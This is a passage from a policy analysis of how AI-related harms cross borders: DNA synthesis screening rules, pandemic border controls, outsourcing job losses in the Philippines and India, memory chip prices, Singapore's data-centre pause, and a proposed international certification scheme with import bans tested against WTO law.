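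| European Union | Proposed Biotech Act, December 2025 | Nobody yet; adoption expected in 2027 |
| United Kingdom | Guidance published in October 2024 | Nobody; compliance is voluntary |
| China | No national screening policy, according to Mehta and Hopkins | Nobody, though some large suppliers have joined an industry scheme |

The American policy is a procurement rule, like the order against DeepSeek, but it also covers laboratories outside government that receive public money. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that these laboratories must buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, only from certified suppliers. Certified suppliers must check their customers, screen orders with software that the standards agency NIST has verified, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. New benchtop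 machines must not run jobs that the software has not authorised.

Laboratories have strong reasons to obey, because a laboratory that commits a violation can immediately lose its funding and be barred from federal money for up to five years. One researcher's violation can also count against a whole university. In *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* ("The United States issues new rules on synthetic DNA"), 王 (2026) quotes Drew Endy of Stanford University, who considers the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress but doubts that NIST will have the money to do so much work so quickly.

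The policy does not cover privately funded buyers, who carry out an estimated 25% of American research on human pathogens, according to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*. A supplier that sells only to them can still choose not to screen. A later president could also weaken the policy without asking Congress.

The EU's proposal would close the equivalent gap by binding every business that makes or sells synthetic DNA in Europe. Member states would audit suppliers and could fine them up to 5% of their annual worldwide revenue. Britain was the second country to publish guidance, DSIT's *UK screening guidance on synthetic nucleic acids for users and providers*, but suppliers that ignore it face no comparable penalty. The Star's *UK plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons* (2026) reported in August that ministers were considering a law.

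Mehta and Hopkins write that China is the largest market without national guidance on screening. The major Chinese suppliers BGI and Tsingke have nevertheless joined the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group whose members promise to screen orders. Such a promise is weaker than an inspection, though, and a company can leave the group.

### How far American buyers can raise standards abroad

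American customers buy about 30% to 40% of the world's synthetic DNA. A supplier that wants their business has to meet American conditions wherever it makes the DNA. Mehta and Hopkins estimate that rules for the American market could plausibly reduce the risk from roughly half of global orders, because some suppliers would screen their other customers too.

As with the EU's condition on training data, compliance depends on how much business is at stake. Suppose screening would cost a company in India $300,000 a year, and the company makes an annual profit of $100,000 from federally funded American laboratories and $400,000 from private American customers. Under the November policy, it would make more money by giving up the federally funded laboratories and keeping its current checks. If the rule covered every American buyer, $500,000 would be at stake and the company would probably pay for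 screening.

A bill before Congress from Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar would require every supplier that sells to American customers to screen DNA orders, with audits and adversarial tests, according to AEI's *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech*. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI and leaders of American DNA companies have signed an open letter supporting mandatory screening (FAI, *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping*, 2026). The DNA companies also have a commercial interest, since many already pay for screening and a law would impose the same cost on their competitors. Mehta and Hopkins warn that such rules can entrench large companies because they can comply more easily. Cheap screening services would reduce that risk.

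Even a law covering all sales to American buyers would leave out suppliers that sell nothing to Americans. Suppliers that do sell to Americans would have to check their customers elsewhere only if Congress made that a condition of selling in the United States. NTI wants the law to cover sales to foreign customers as well.

Checking half of the world's DNA orders would remove less than half of the danger, because a malicious buyer looks for a supplier that does not check, while honest laboratories choose on price and quality. The pull of the American market can lead most of the nineteen careful companies in the example above to screen orders, and it can make the twentieth harder to find. But it has little influence over the twentieth if that company serves only local customers. The government where it operates then has to act, perhaps with foreign money and technical help. The Star likewise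 notes that British regulation can have only a limited effect unless other major centres of DNA production coordinate with Britain.

Governments also need one another's help with investigations. Purchasing conditions that make companies screen orders do not oblige governments to share suspects' names. If a supplier in Shanghai refuses a suspicious order, the buyer may then approach a company in Boston, which would benefit from a warning. Mehta and Hopkins observe that mistrust between the United States and China can discourage the sharing of information about customers.

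### Surveillance, vaccines and borders

A country can reduce the damage from an outbreak without anyone else's permission. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University, also quoted by 王, considers screening necessary but wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparations. Both protect people whether an outbreak is natural or deliberate, so they are worth paying for even if AI turns out to add little to the risk.

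Britain announced an AI Biosecurity Lab in October 2026 to detect outbreaks earlier and develop vaccines and treatments faster. The government is providing £100 million, and OpenAI and Anthropic have promised up to £200 million in computing power, model credits and technical support, according to the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026). Britain therefore depends on two American companies for most of the lab's resources, but a country that refused frontier AI would have to do this work without such tools.

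Early detection matters because every other response starts when someone notices the outbreak. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) treats COVID-19 as a test of biological monitoring and examines where existing systems failed. Border officers can also intercept dangerous goods if they recognise them. *Enhancing Border Biosecurity in the Age of AI-Enabled Biology* (Atanda, 2026) points out that American officers may seize suspect biological material but have no standard procedure for identifying it. Infected travellers are harder to identify than dangerous parcels because they may look and feel well.

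Closing the border to people mostly delays an outbreak. If infections double every three days, a travel ban that cuts infected arrivals by 90% delays the outbreak by about ten days, because it starts at a tenth of the size and needs about 3.3 doublings to make up the difference. A ban that kept out 99% of infected travellers would delay it by about twenty days. For a much longer delay, a country has to quarantine nearly everyone who arrives and eliminate any outbreak that still occurs.

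During the COVID-19 pandemic, border controls helped keep the virus out of some countries for a time but failed to do so in others. From 2 February 2020 the United States barred most foreign travellers who had recently been in China, but it had already confirmed its first case in January, and infected people also arrived from Europe. New Zealand closed its border to almost everyone except citizens and residents in March 2020 and soon required those who returned to enter supervised quarantine. It had also recorded cases by then, but a strict lockdown ended the first outbreak, and the country then had long periods with no known spread outside quarantine. The Delta variant got past these controls in August 2021, and the Omicron variant spread widely early in 2022.

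New Zealand's delay was still very valuable. By the time Omicron spread, about nine in ten people aged 12 and over had received two doses of a vaccine that did not exist when the border closed. A ten-day delay would have been far too short for that, though it could have helped hospitals prepare. The closure also did serious harm, because foreign tourism almost stopped and many citizens abroad waited months for a place in quarantine. New Zealand is a group of islands with few points of entry, and a country with long land borders and thousands of people commuting across them every day would find it much harder to gain two years. Faster vaccine development would make even a short delay more useful.

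## Call-centre jobs, chip prices and other harms carried by trade

A country cannot make foreign customers keep buying its services. The Philippines earns a large part of its foreign income from outsourcing companies that answer telephones, process insurance claims and keep accounts for businesses abroad, many of them American. The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026) puts the industry's 2025 revenue at $40 billion, about 8% of the country's economic output, and its workforce at about 1.9 million. If the customers replace these workers with software, Filipinos lose income even if nobody in the Philippines uses AI.

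### How a foreign customer removes the work

A telephone company in Ohio might pay a firm in Manila to answer questions about bills. If an AI system becomes good enough to handle the easy calls, or to suggest answers to the Manila staff, the Ohio company can demand a lower price or automate the calls itself. Either way, the Manila firm needs fewer people. It hires fewer graduates and may dismiss some staff, and nearby shops lose customers. Philippine law doesn't bind the Ohio managers whose decision causes these losses.

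A Philippine ban on AI could speed up the loss of call-centre jobs. Suppose a Manila firm charges an Ohio company $1,000 to handle a batch of calls, and the company could automate the batch for $900. AI software that helps the firm's staff would lower its price to $850, so it would keep the contract, but a ban would rule out that software and the firm would lose the contract. If the cost of automation later fell to $500 a batch, the firm would lose the contract even with the software.

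Low wages give Filipino call-centre workers some protection from being replaced by AI, because software that is cheaper than employing an American may still cost more than employing a Filipino. Rogelberg reports in *The AI boom hasn’t stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor* that Filipino call-centre workers earn about $243 to $1,948 a month, compared with an American average of about $2,866. This protection weakens as AI gets cheaper.

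Customers in India's much larger outsourcing industry are already demanding better terms because of AI. Reuters' *AI reshapes India's IT services sector contracts* (2026) reports that clients of Persistent Systems, a mid-sized firm, want the same work for 25% to 30% less. At 25% less, a supplier must do a third more work to earn the same revenue. Other customers have taken tasks in-house, and many now pay for results instead of hours worked. The German utility E.ON, for example, reportedly pays the Indian firm HCLTech nothing for the first year of one such contract, and later payments depend partly on efficiency gains. A supplier that could not use AI would find it very hard to make money on those terms.

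Customers may also buy more of a service when it gets cheaper. The Straits Times cites a 2025 study in which AI assistance let customer-support staff resolve 15% more issues an hour. If demand stayed the same, a firm would need 13% fewer people, and demand would have to grow by 15% for all its staff to keep their jobs. Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment company Apollo, believes demand is growing enough. He calls this an example of the Jevons paradox, named after the economist who observed in 1865 that people burned more coal once steam engines used it more efficiently.

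### Jobs and revenue in 2025 and 2026

The Philippine industry grew in 2025. Its workforce rose by 3.7%, and the part that includes call centres added about 60,000 people, reaching 1.68 million. Forecasts are less cheerful. In July 2026 the industry's association, IBPAP (2026), published a new range for 2028, which it presented as a shift from "capacity to capability". Cruz (2026), in *AI, global competition force Philippines’ IT-BPM industry to cut targets*, compares the range with the much higher targets it replaced:

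| Year | Revenue | Jobs |
|---|---|---|
| 2025, reported | $40 billion | 1.9 million |
| 2026, forecast | $42.3 billion | 1.96 million |
| 2027, forecast | $45.3 billion | 1.99 million |
| 2028, worse case | $43.3 billion | 1.85 million |
| 2028, best case | $50.5 billion | 2.14 million |
| 2028, old target | $59 billion | 2.5 million |

In the worse case, the industry would earn 8% more in 2028 than in 2025 but employ 50,000 fewer people. Filipino companies could therefore do reasonably well while young Filipinos found it harder to get a first job.

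The gap between the old and new targets does not measure jobs lost to AI. To reach 2.5 million, the workforce would have had to grow 9.6% a year from 2025, far above the actual rate. The association's president, Jack Madrid, also mentioned competition from countries such as Egypt, Poland and Vietnam, and customers taking longer to decide.

Slok's evidence that AI has not displaced workers is weaker than it first appears. He cites the fall in Philippine unemployment from 9% in 2021 to about 5% in July 2026, but 2021 was a pandemic year. Outsourcing also employs only about 4% of Filipino workers, so losing 100,000 jobs would raise unemployment by roughly 0.2 percentage points, which other changes could easily hide. His employment figures are more persuasive. The industry's workforce nearly doubled between 2016 and 2025, although growth in 2025 was about half the period's average of around 7%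 a year.

India's figures conflict. Nasscom, the industry association, estimated in *India's tech industry continues to redefine AI-led transformation, efficiency and skilling* (2026) that the tech industry's revenue grew by 6.1% to $315 billion in the year to March 2026, and that its workforce grew by 2.3%. Deccan Chronicle's *India's Tech Sector To Expand 6% To $315 Billion in Fiscal 2026* put the net gain at 135,000 jobs, for a total of 5.95 million. These estimates date from February, before the year had ended.

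Since then, some reports have shown large employers hiring and others have shown them cutting jobs. *India's Top IT Firms Add 16,055 Employees* (Das, 2026) found that the five largest firms added 16,055 people between April and September 2026. They added only 3,097 in the same months of 2025, when the largest, Tata Consultancy Services (TCS), was carrying out mass layoffs. Reuters puts those layoffs at more than 12,000 and Das at nearly 20,000. Yet Mathrubhumi, an Indian newspaper, reported in October that the workforce of major technology companies had fallen by 3% in 2026, based on data from the staffing company Xpheno. Semafor's *India’s IT sector downsizes amid AI disruption* (2026) mentions cuts of up to 6% at several large employers. The reports probably cover different companies and months, so their figures can't be combined into a national total.

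Some jobs lost at large Indian firms may also move to smaller Indian rivals. Revenue at TCS and three other large firms grew by only 1% to 3% in the second quarter of 2026, according to Reuters, while revenue at two mid-sized firms grew faster, by 16% at Persistent and by a third at Coforge. AI has made a huge workforce less of an advantage in winning contracts, which hurts the large firms, but some of the work stays in India.

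The evidence for lower prices is therefore stronger than the evidence for national job losses. Industry totals cannot show how many jobs have been lost to AI, because hiring might have been faster without it. The first people to lose out may be those whom companies never hire. The Straits Times cites an August 2026 Stanford study of American payrolls, which found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations exposed to AI lagged behind that of their peers, mainly because of weaker hiring. The researchers did not claim that AI caused the gap.

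### Jobs that a rule can protect

A country can make rules to protect jobs when its own residents buy the service. The Philippine government could require banks to let customers speak to a person, and the banks would have to obey or give up their Filipino customers. It has no such power over the Ohio company.

| Job in the Philippines | Who buys the service | What a Philippine rule can do |
|---|---|---|
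| Nurse in a Manila hospital | Residents | Require a minimum number of nurses |
| Agent who answers calls for a Filipino bank | Residents | Require the bank to offer a human agent |
| Agent who answers calls for an Ohio company | A foreign firm | Keep the agent from using AI, but not keep the contract |
| Worker who assembles electronics for export | Foreign firms | Keep the factory from automating, but not make foreigners pay its higher price |

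Most of India's technology work is for export, where domestic rules can't protect it. Nasscom estimates that exports brought in $246 billion of the industry's $315 billion in revenue, with the remaining 22% or so coming from customers at home. Indian IT services companies get 80% to 90% of their revenue from the United States and Europe, according to ICRA's *IT Services* (2026).

The United States can influence where call-centre jobs go in a way the Philippines can't, because the callers are Americans. A bill in Congress, the Keep Call Centers in America Act, would let callers ask for an agent in the United States, and the Federal Communications Commission has proposed its own measures to bring call centres back to the country. The Star's *US plans to curb the call centre industry* (2026) reports that the Philippines and India are preparing to resist. Even before any rule takes effect, companies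 could postpone expansion in Manila, which would look much like a loss to AI in the employment figures. American workers might gain less than Filipino workers lose, since a company that has to leave Manila can automate its calls instead of hiring in Ohio.

Protecting jobs at home also costs the residents who buy the service. If a Filipino bank has to keep 1,000 agents when it needs only 700, its customers or owners pay the other 300 salaries. That may be worthwhile if it prevents a sudden wave of unemployment, or if customers value talking to a person. A permanent rule is harder to justify, particularly if the same money could retrain the 300 agents.

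### Leicht's argument against sheltering

Leicht argues that a country which keeps out foreign AI to protect a weaker domestic product will have to protect more and more of its economy. In his account, local companies have to use the weaker product, so they work less efficiently than their competitors abroad. Exporters can no longer sell at world prices, just as high energy prices have made some countries' factories uncompetitive. The exporters then ask for protection too, which raises costs for the companies that buy from them. By the time the government wants to reverse course, the gap with other countries may be so large that opening up would be very painful.

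He adds that earlier successes are a poor guide. Taiwan and South Korea protected young industries and later opened them to world competition, but both economies were growing faster than the rest of the world. An ageing European country that shut out AI would be trying to catch up with countries that were pulling away from it.

The mechanism is sound, but its strength depends on how much exporters use the protected service. If a call centre spends 5% of its budget on accountants, a rule that makes accountants 20% more expensive adds only 1% to its costs. If the rule instead affected half its budget, its costs would rise by 10%, and it could lose contracts. A rule on hospital nurses would hardly affect it. Sheltering one sector therefore need not lead to sheltering others, and a government can limit the danger by not sheltering the services exporters rely on.

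Leicht also assumes that AI will keep improving quickly and that the best model will keep a real advantage over cheaper ones. If models slightly behind the frontier turn out to be good enough for most work, a country loses less by refusing the leading one. Italy's four-week block on ChatGPT was too short to test this. Leicht concedes that a sheltered country might keep growing, but he worries mainly that it would fall behind others. A rich country might accept that in exchange for stability, but the Philippines, where incomes are much lower, would give up growth that it needs more.

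The case for protection has better support in economics than Leicht's essay might suggest. In *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development* (2021), the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz warned that AI could reverse the gains developing countries had made by joining the world economy. One reason is that their terms of trade, the price of what a country sells relative to what it buys, could fall. If AI lowers the world price of clerical work by a quarter and the price of oil stays the same, the Philippines would have to sell a third more clerical work to pay for the same oil. The Philippines can therefore become poorer even if the world as a whole becomes richer.

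Within one country, a government can tax those who gain from AI and compensate those who lose, but the Philippine government can't tax the Ohio company's savings to support a dismissed agent in Manila. Korinek and Stiglitz therefore look to international rules on tax and competition that would share the gains more widely. They also want governments to steer innovation towards technology that increases the demand for workers. Their analysis explains why a country may have good reason to resent AI that it never chose, but a ban at home would not protect it from the fall in export prices.

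Leicht's remedies suit rich countries better than poor ones. He wants countries without a leading developer to secure access to American models, for example by offering sites and electricity for data centres. He recommends Danish "flexicurity", which lets companies dismiss workers easily but gives those workers generous temporary benefits and retraining. He also advises countries to specialise in things that an AI economy will still need, such as factory equipment, or that AI will not make cheaper, such as tourism. The Philippines could develop its tourism and health care, but it has a much smaller tax base than Denmark to pay 1.9 million people while they retrain. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* (2025) expects low-income countries to have especially little bargaining power, and warns that the digital work their people have moved into is among the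 most exposed.

Relying on imported AI also exposes a country to higher prices once it depends on a supplier, rationing when computing power is scarce, and a complete cut-off, as Leicht writes in *Import Imperatives*. The US government's June 2026 order already cut foreign users off temporarily from Anthropic's best models. Leicht suggests signing contracts with several suppliers and keeping a less capable model from a close ally in reserve. The reserve would cost money in normal years, but a country could maintain it without forcing companies to use it.

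Leicht's argument holds for call centres and similar exporters in the Philippines, which need AI to keep whatever work remains. It is much weaker against rules for hospitals, schools or banking for local customers. A government could protect some jobs in those services while letting call centres buy the best software they can find.

### Memory chips and the price of a phone

A farmer outside Manila who never uses AI may still pay more for her next phone because of it. Phones, computers and the servers in AI data centres all need memory chips, and the same few companies supply them. Memory for AI processors takes about three times as much silicon per gigabyte as ordinary memory, according to Micron, one of the largest makers. When data-centre owners offer more money, the makers shift production towards them, leaving less memory for phones. New factories take years to build, so prices rise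 in the meantime.

If manufacturers stop making cheap models, the average price of a smartphone could rise by 29% in a year even if the remaining models cost the same as before. For a farmer, that may be worse than a price rise, because the phone she could afford is no longer on sale.

Banning AI at home would barely help people who buy cheap phones. If a country accounted for 0.5% of the world's AI orders for memory, and AI orders worldwide took half of all capacity, a complete ban would free 0.25% of the supply. A government that charges a 12% value-added tax on cheap phones could instead remove it. A phone that had gone from $100 to $129 would then cost about $115, but the government would have less to spend on other things.

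The higher price is a market harm, like the lost contract in Manila, and some people gain from it too. South Korea, home to two of the three leading memory makers, earns more from its exports. High prices also give the makers a reason to build factories, which should eventually make memory cheaper. A country would find it hard to persuade other governments to ration data centres for the sake of phone buyers alone.

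### What Singapore's data-centre moratorium moved

Data centres use land, electricity and often large amounts of water for cooling. These burdens fall where the centres are built, so a planning authority can avoid them by refusing permission to build, either case by case or through a moratorium (a temporary halt) on new projects.

Singapore paused new data centres in 2019 because it was short of land and power. Existing ones used about 7% of the country's electricity in 2020. The government lifted the pause in January 2022 but still limited new capacity. It invited companies to compete for a small amount, on condition that their buildings were energy-efficient, and in July 2023 it chose four proposals totalling about 80 megawatts. The pause did not remove the existing centres, but it let Singapore decide how much more land and power to give to data centres.

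Many operators instead built in Johor, the Malaysian state across a narrow strait from Singapore. Johor's data-centre capacity rose from about 10 megawatts in 2021 to more than 1,300 in 2024, counting projects still planned or under construction. Singapore's pause doesn't explain all of this growth, since Johor also had cheap land and the AI boom began soon after the pause ended. Singaporeans could keep using the services over cables, while people in Johor had to share their water and power with the new data centres. Johor then set up a committee to vet projects, and by November 2024 it had turned down nearly 30% of applications.

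A country that refuses data centres also cannot follow Leicht's recommendation to offer sites and electricity in exchange for access to AI. Singapore could give up this option more easily than most countries because it is rich and already had many data centres.

Greenhouse gases warm Singapore equally whether a power station emits them there or in Malaysia. Singapore generates most of its electricity from natural gas and emits roughly 0.4 kilograms of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour. The figure for mainland Malaysia, which burns a lot of coal, is roughly 0.75. A data centre that draws 100 megawatts all year uses 876 million kilowatt-hours, so it causes about 350,000 tonnes of emissions on Singapore's grid and about 660,000 on Malaysia's. Moving the data centre from Singapore to Malaysia nearly doubles its emissions, unless the operator pays for additional clean power. Moving it to Norway,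 which generates most of its electricity from hydropower, would reduce them.

A moratorium can lower total emissions if it makes computing so expensive that companies build less capacity, but that is unlikely when a neighbour offers cheap land. If an emissions limit covered both Singapore and Malaysia, operators could not avoid it by moving across the strait. Without such a limit, Singapore could still pay for new solar power in Johor, which would do more for the climate than refusing another data centre at home.

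## A proposal to ban imports made with uncertified AI

A country can use trade to influence how others make AI, as the EU does by requiring companies that sell general-purpose models there to respect copyright. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposed a much broader measure. An international body would check how well each country regulates advanced AI, and member countries would ban imports made with AI from countries that failed the check. Members could also refuse to sell those countries the chips that AI developers need.

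Turning back a toy with toxic paint protects the children who would have played with it, but a washing machine designed with an uncertified AI model may be safe, so barring it protects no buyer. A ban on imports made with uncertified AI helps only if the exporting country wants the sales badly enough to start regulating its AI developers. If it does, people in the importing country gain some protection from harms that customs officers could not stop, such as a virus designed abroad with AI.

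### Certifying countries instead of firms

The proposed International AI Organization would write minimum standards, audit each country's laws and regulators, and certify the countries that met the standards. It would cover civilian AI only. Trager and colleagues suggest that a certified country should require licences for:

- models whose training takes more than a set amount of computing, for example 10²⁴ calculations
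- the firms that train such models
- data centres with more than about 1,000 specialised chips, which could not rent computing power to unlicensed firms

The organisation would certify countries rather than firms, partly to protect trade secrets. A foreign inspector who examined how a leading developer trained its models could take that knowledge home, so national regulators would do the inspecting. They can also impose penalties, which an international body usually can't. A small state without enough experts could ask the organisation to monitor its firms. But a careful developer in a country with lax regulation could not get a certificate by itself. It would have to move its work abroad or persuade its government to regulate.

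In a stricter version of the scheme, a country would have to ban uncertified imports to keep its own certificate. International agreements often fail because each member leaves it to others to punish violators. Under this rule, a member that stopped enforcing the ban would lose access to the other members' markets. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that the requirement makes the scheme harder to launch, and that other members could drop it if a few large markets left.

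Few countries may be ready for a demanding audit. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries using public information up to the end of August. Most had relatively good institutions but were weaker at testing AI, verifying compliance and holding developers accountable. Fewer than 30% (at most seven countries) had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses. The assessment was not designed to rank or exclude countries, but it suggests that a standard strict enough to change much would initially shut out most of the world.

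### Aviation, shipping and money laundering

Trager and colleagues modelled the scheme on three existing systems, in which an international body assesses countries and national authorities act on the results.

| Field | Who assesses countries | What can happen to a country that falls short | Evidence of success in the proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation | International Civil Aviation Organization | The United States can bar its airlines | 41 accidents worldwide in 1944 and 23 in 2019 |
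| Shipping | International Maritime Organization | Foreign ports can detain its ships or refuse them entry | No figure for results |
| Money laundering | Financial Action Task Force | The task force puts it on a public "grey" or "black" list | 36% of countries complied in 2012 and 76% in 2022 |

The aviation figures look impressive because passenger numbers grew many thousandfold over the same period. But aircraft, weather forecasting and pilot training also improved, and the world was at war in 1944. Nearly every country belongs to the aviation organisation, so its members can't be compared with a group of non-members.

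The money-laundering figure shows that countries adopted rules, not that criminals laundered less money. Trager and colleagues say in a note that the task force's effectiveness is hard to measure because trends in money laundering are hard to track. They also cite a 2022 review by Steven Hoffman and colleagues, which found that treaties with trade or financial penalties were the most likely to achieve their aims. This finding supports the proposal, although governments may accept such penalties mainly where they already agree on the goal.

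Aviation also shows how one country's decision can put pressure on another. After a Russian charter flight from Sharm el Sheikh in Egypt crashed in 2015, Britain stopped flights to and from the airport. Other governments can follow such a decision, and the aviation organisation can advise the country under pressure on what to fix. In 2016 its auditors found a serious safety problem in Kyrgyzstan, and experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States went there to help solve it. An AI organisation could help poorer countries in the same way.

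The comparison with aircraft and ships is weaker at the border. An unsafe aircraft is itself the danger, so an American ban protects the people it would have flown over, even if the airline's home country never improves. Aircraft and ships also have to land or dock somewhere, while an AI model can contribute to a product without passing through any port.

### How much of the market members need

A ban changes a firm's conduct only if losing the members' market would cost it more than complying. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a firm has revenue of 100 and a profit margin of 10%, and that complying with the standards would cost it 4. If a ban took away 30% of its sales, it would lose 3 in profit, so it would do better to stay out. If the ban took away 50%, it would lose 5, and complying would be cheaper. The turning point is 40%:

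share of sales lost × revenue × margin = cost of complying

0.4 × 100 × 0.1 = 4

One new member can therefore change the firm's decision. If members buy 35% of the firm's output, it stays out, but if another country joins and raises their share to 45%, it complies. With a higher profit margin of 20%, the turning point would fall to 20% of sales. The pressure is weaker if the firm can find other customers. If it lost sales of 50 but sold 15 of that elsewhere at the same margin, it would lose only 3.5 in profit and would stay out.

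Because the scheme certifies countries, the firm's government also has to be persuaded. Suppose a country has ten such firms, compliance would cost them 40 in total, and a regulator would cost another 8. If the ban would cost all ten firms 5 each, the country saves 2 by regulating. If only four of them sell to members, the ban costs the country 20, so its government has little commercial reason to spend 48, though it might still regulate for the safety of its own people.

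Countries with large home markets are the hardest to influence. An American developer that makes 70% of its sales at home could lose at most 30% of them to a foreign ban, which would cost the firm in the example only 3. The United States and China, which both have large home markets, produced almost nine in ten of the notable models of 2024. A group of countries that included neither would probably have the most influence over countries that build few leading models.

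### The Brussels effect

A large market can also spread its rules without certifying anyone. The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls this the "Brussels effect", after the EU, whose rules often spread this way. A foreign company may follow an EU rule everywhere because making a single version of its product is cheaper, and foreign governments may copy the rule into their own laws. Trager and colleagues give the GDPR as the clearest example. Apple, Facebook, Google and Microsoft changed their privacy policies to keep their European business, and the law influenced regulation in at least 120 countries. But many of those countries already had privacy laws, so the number does not show how much the GDPR changed.

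A developer has reason to apply an EU rule worldwide when doing so costs less than keeping a separate version for the EU. Suppose that applying the rule worldwide costs 4, while making a separate EU version costs 2 and maintaining it costs another 3. The developer saves 1 by applying the rule everywhere. If maintenance cost only 1, the developer would follow the rule in the EU alone.

AI developers can cheaply vary a chatbot's behavior by user location, as X said it would do with Grok. Training a leading model twice costs far more. The Brussels effect should therefore be stronger for rules on how developers train and test models than for rules on what the models may produce.

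The Brussels effect requires no treaty, but it reaches only firms that sell in the EU. The import ban would reach further down the supply chain by giving a washing-machine factory in Vietnam a reason to avoid an uncertified model, even if that model's developer had no European customers.

### Chips as a second source of pressure

Members could put more pressure on a developer by refusing to sell it chips. Computing power is easier to control than the other two ingredients of AI, data and algorithms, because chips can't be copied the way files can, and few companies can make the most advanced ones. If a chip ban cost the American developer in the example another 2, its total loss would rise from 3 to 5, and it would comply.

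Members could hardly threaten to withhold chips from the United States, whose companies design most of the leading ones. The threat would work best against countries that have to import chips. It would also do little about existing models, because running a model takes much less computing power than training one.

Countries that export the same technology would have to act together, because each would otherwise be tempted to sell to buyers the others had refused. Governments already coordinate export controls on missile parts and on equipment for making chemical weapons, and they have a "no undercut" policy to prevent such sales.

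A penalty changes conduct only if the target country knows how to end it. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, mainly to slow a military and economic rival, and passing an AI safety law would not automatically free China from the restrictions. In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China a more powerful chip in return for 25% of the revenue. Trager and colleagues expect certification to be necessary but not sufficient for buying chips. A country that might be refused chips anyway has less reason to seek certification.

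### What world trade law allows

World Trade Organization (WTO) agreements generally require a member to treat its trading partners equally. A government that admitted cars from a certified country but refused identical cars from an uncertified one would therefore need a legal justification.

Under the general exceptions, a government may restrict trade when necessary to protect life or health, among other aims. It must not discriminate arbitrarily between countries or use safety as a pretext for protecting its own industry.

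The security exception looks broader, since it allows a state any action "which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests". Trager and colleagues believe it could cover restrictions on AI. An article on Bot Populi, a website on technology and global justice, describes the exception as extremely limited because it applies only to nuclear materials, military supplies and wartime. The text also covers an "emergency in international relations", and a WTO panel ruled in 2019 that judges may check whether one exists. The United States insists that each country decides this for itself. A permanent ban that also applied to friendly countries would be hard to justify as a response to an emergency.

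A government that relied on the general exceptions would have to show that its ban was necessary. WTO judges weigh four things:

- how important the aim is
- how much the measure contributes to it
- how much trade the measure restricts
- whether a less restrictive measure is reasonably available

Protecting people from dangerous AI would easily count as important. The other parts of the test would be harder to meet. A panel might accept that refusing to admit an uncertified model reduces risk, but doubt that refusing a washing machine made with one does. It might also decide that members could have certified individual developers instead. Trager and colleagues think their restrictions would probably pass the test if they effectively reduced risk, but a government would have to prove that they do.

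### Shrimp, turtles and production methods

Governments have long argued about whether a country may refuse an import because of how it was made. In the best-known case, the United States refused shrimp from countries that it had not certified as protecting sea turtles from fishing nets, although the shrimp themselves were no different.

In 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body accepted that a country could restrict trade to protect turtles but found that the United States had done so unfairly. The United States had expected other countries to adopt essentially its own programme, refused shrimp from uncertified countries even if the boat had used turtle-safe nets, and negotiated seriously with some exporters but not others. After the ruling, it agreed to accept comparably effective programmes, and in 2001 the Appellate Body upheld the revised rule against a complaint from Malaysia.

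The case suggests that a scheme can certify countries if those running it negotiate with all of them and accept different ways of reaching the same result. The AI proposal has an advantage because an international body would write the standards, and the WTO's agreement on technical rules favours international standards over national ones. The proposal is more vulnerable in how it treats a careful developer in a careless country, who is in much the same position as the fisherman with turtle-safe nets.

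### Whether AI is a good or a service

The WTO has one main agreement for goods and another for services, and AI can fall under either.

| What a customer buys | Probable classification |
|---|---|
| A car with built-in driving software | Good |
| A washing machine that engineers designed with AI | Good, with a dispute about production methods |
| A subscription to a chatbot on foreign servers | Service |
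| A model to download | Unsettled |

The difference between goods and services matters because a country's duty to open its market to foreign services covers only the kinds of service it has listed. A government that has not listed the relevant service may be freer to refuse a foreign chatbot than a foreign car, though it must still generally treat its trading partners equally. WTO members began studying online trade in 1998 and still have not decided whether electronic transmissions are goods or services, according to *A Turning Point for Digital Trade Policy* (Jose, 2026).

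A digital trade agreement could also make AI harder to audit. Bot Populi warned that barring governments from requiring companies to disclose source code would threaten efforts to hold AI systems accountable. The WTO e-commerce text that negotiators finished in 2024 left out such a ban, but some regional agreements contain one, usually with exceptions for regulators. A country bound by such an agreement would have to check that the exceptions allow the inspections its regulator needs for certification.

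### Trade disputes and digital duties in 2026

A country that challenged the import ban might win and still get no remedy. WTO panels continue to hear cases, but the Appellate Body has had too few members to decide appeals since December 2019. A government that loses before a panel can therefore leave the case undecided by appealing. On 24 November 2026, 132 members proposed for the 102nd time that the WTO fill the vacancies, and the United States again refused, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026). The United States accuses the Appellate Body of inventing obligations not in the WTO agreements. Some members have agreed to settle appeals among themselves by arbitration.

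This weakness would help the import ban survive a legal challenge from a country outside the arbitration arrangement. It would also leave members with little legal protection if that country retaliated.

A separate promise on digital trade lapsed in March 2026. WTO members had agreed since 1998 not to charge customs duties on electronic transmissions. The US trade representative's *Press Release Regarding the WTO’s 14th Ministerial Conference* (2026) reports that Brazil and Turkey blocked a US proposal to extend the promise to the end of 2030. Jose explains that the two countries preferred a two-year extension. Turkey said in May that it would no longer block a temporary extension, but a WTO meeting in October ended without a decision, as Law360's *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions* reports. At the end of November the WTO's head said that substantive talks had not resumed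 in any area of negotiation. The next ministerial conference is due in 2028 (WTO's *Director-General urges members to turn engagement into results ahead of next Ministerial* (2026)).

The lapse lets governments consider a duty on AI services from uncertified countries, a milder measure than a ban. It does not make it easier to ban uncertified AI, since the promise concerned only duties. The promise covered software, according to the World Economic Forum's *MC14 in Yaoundé* (2026), though members never agreed whether it protected the content of a transmission or only the signal carrying it.

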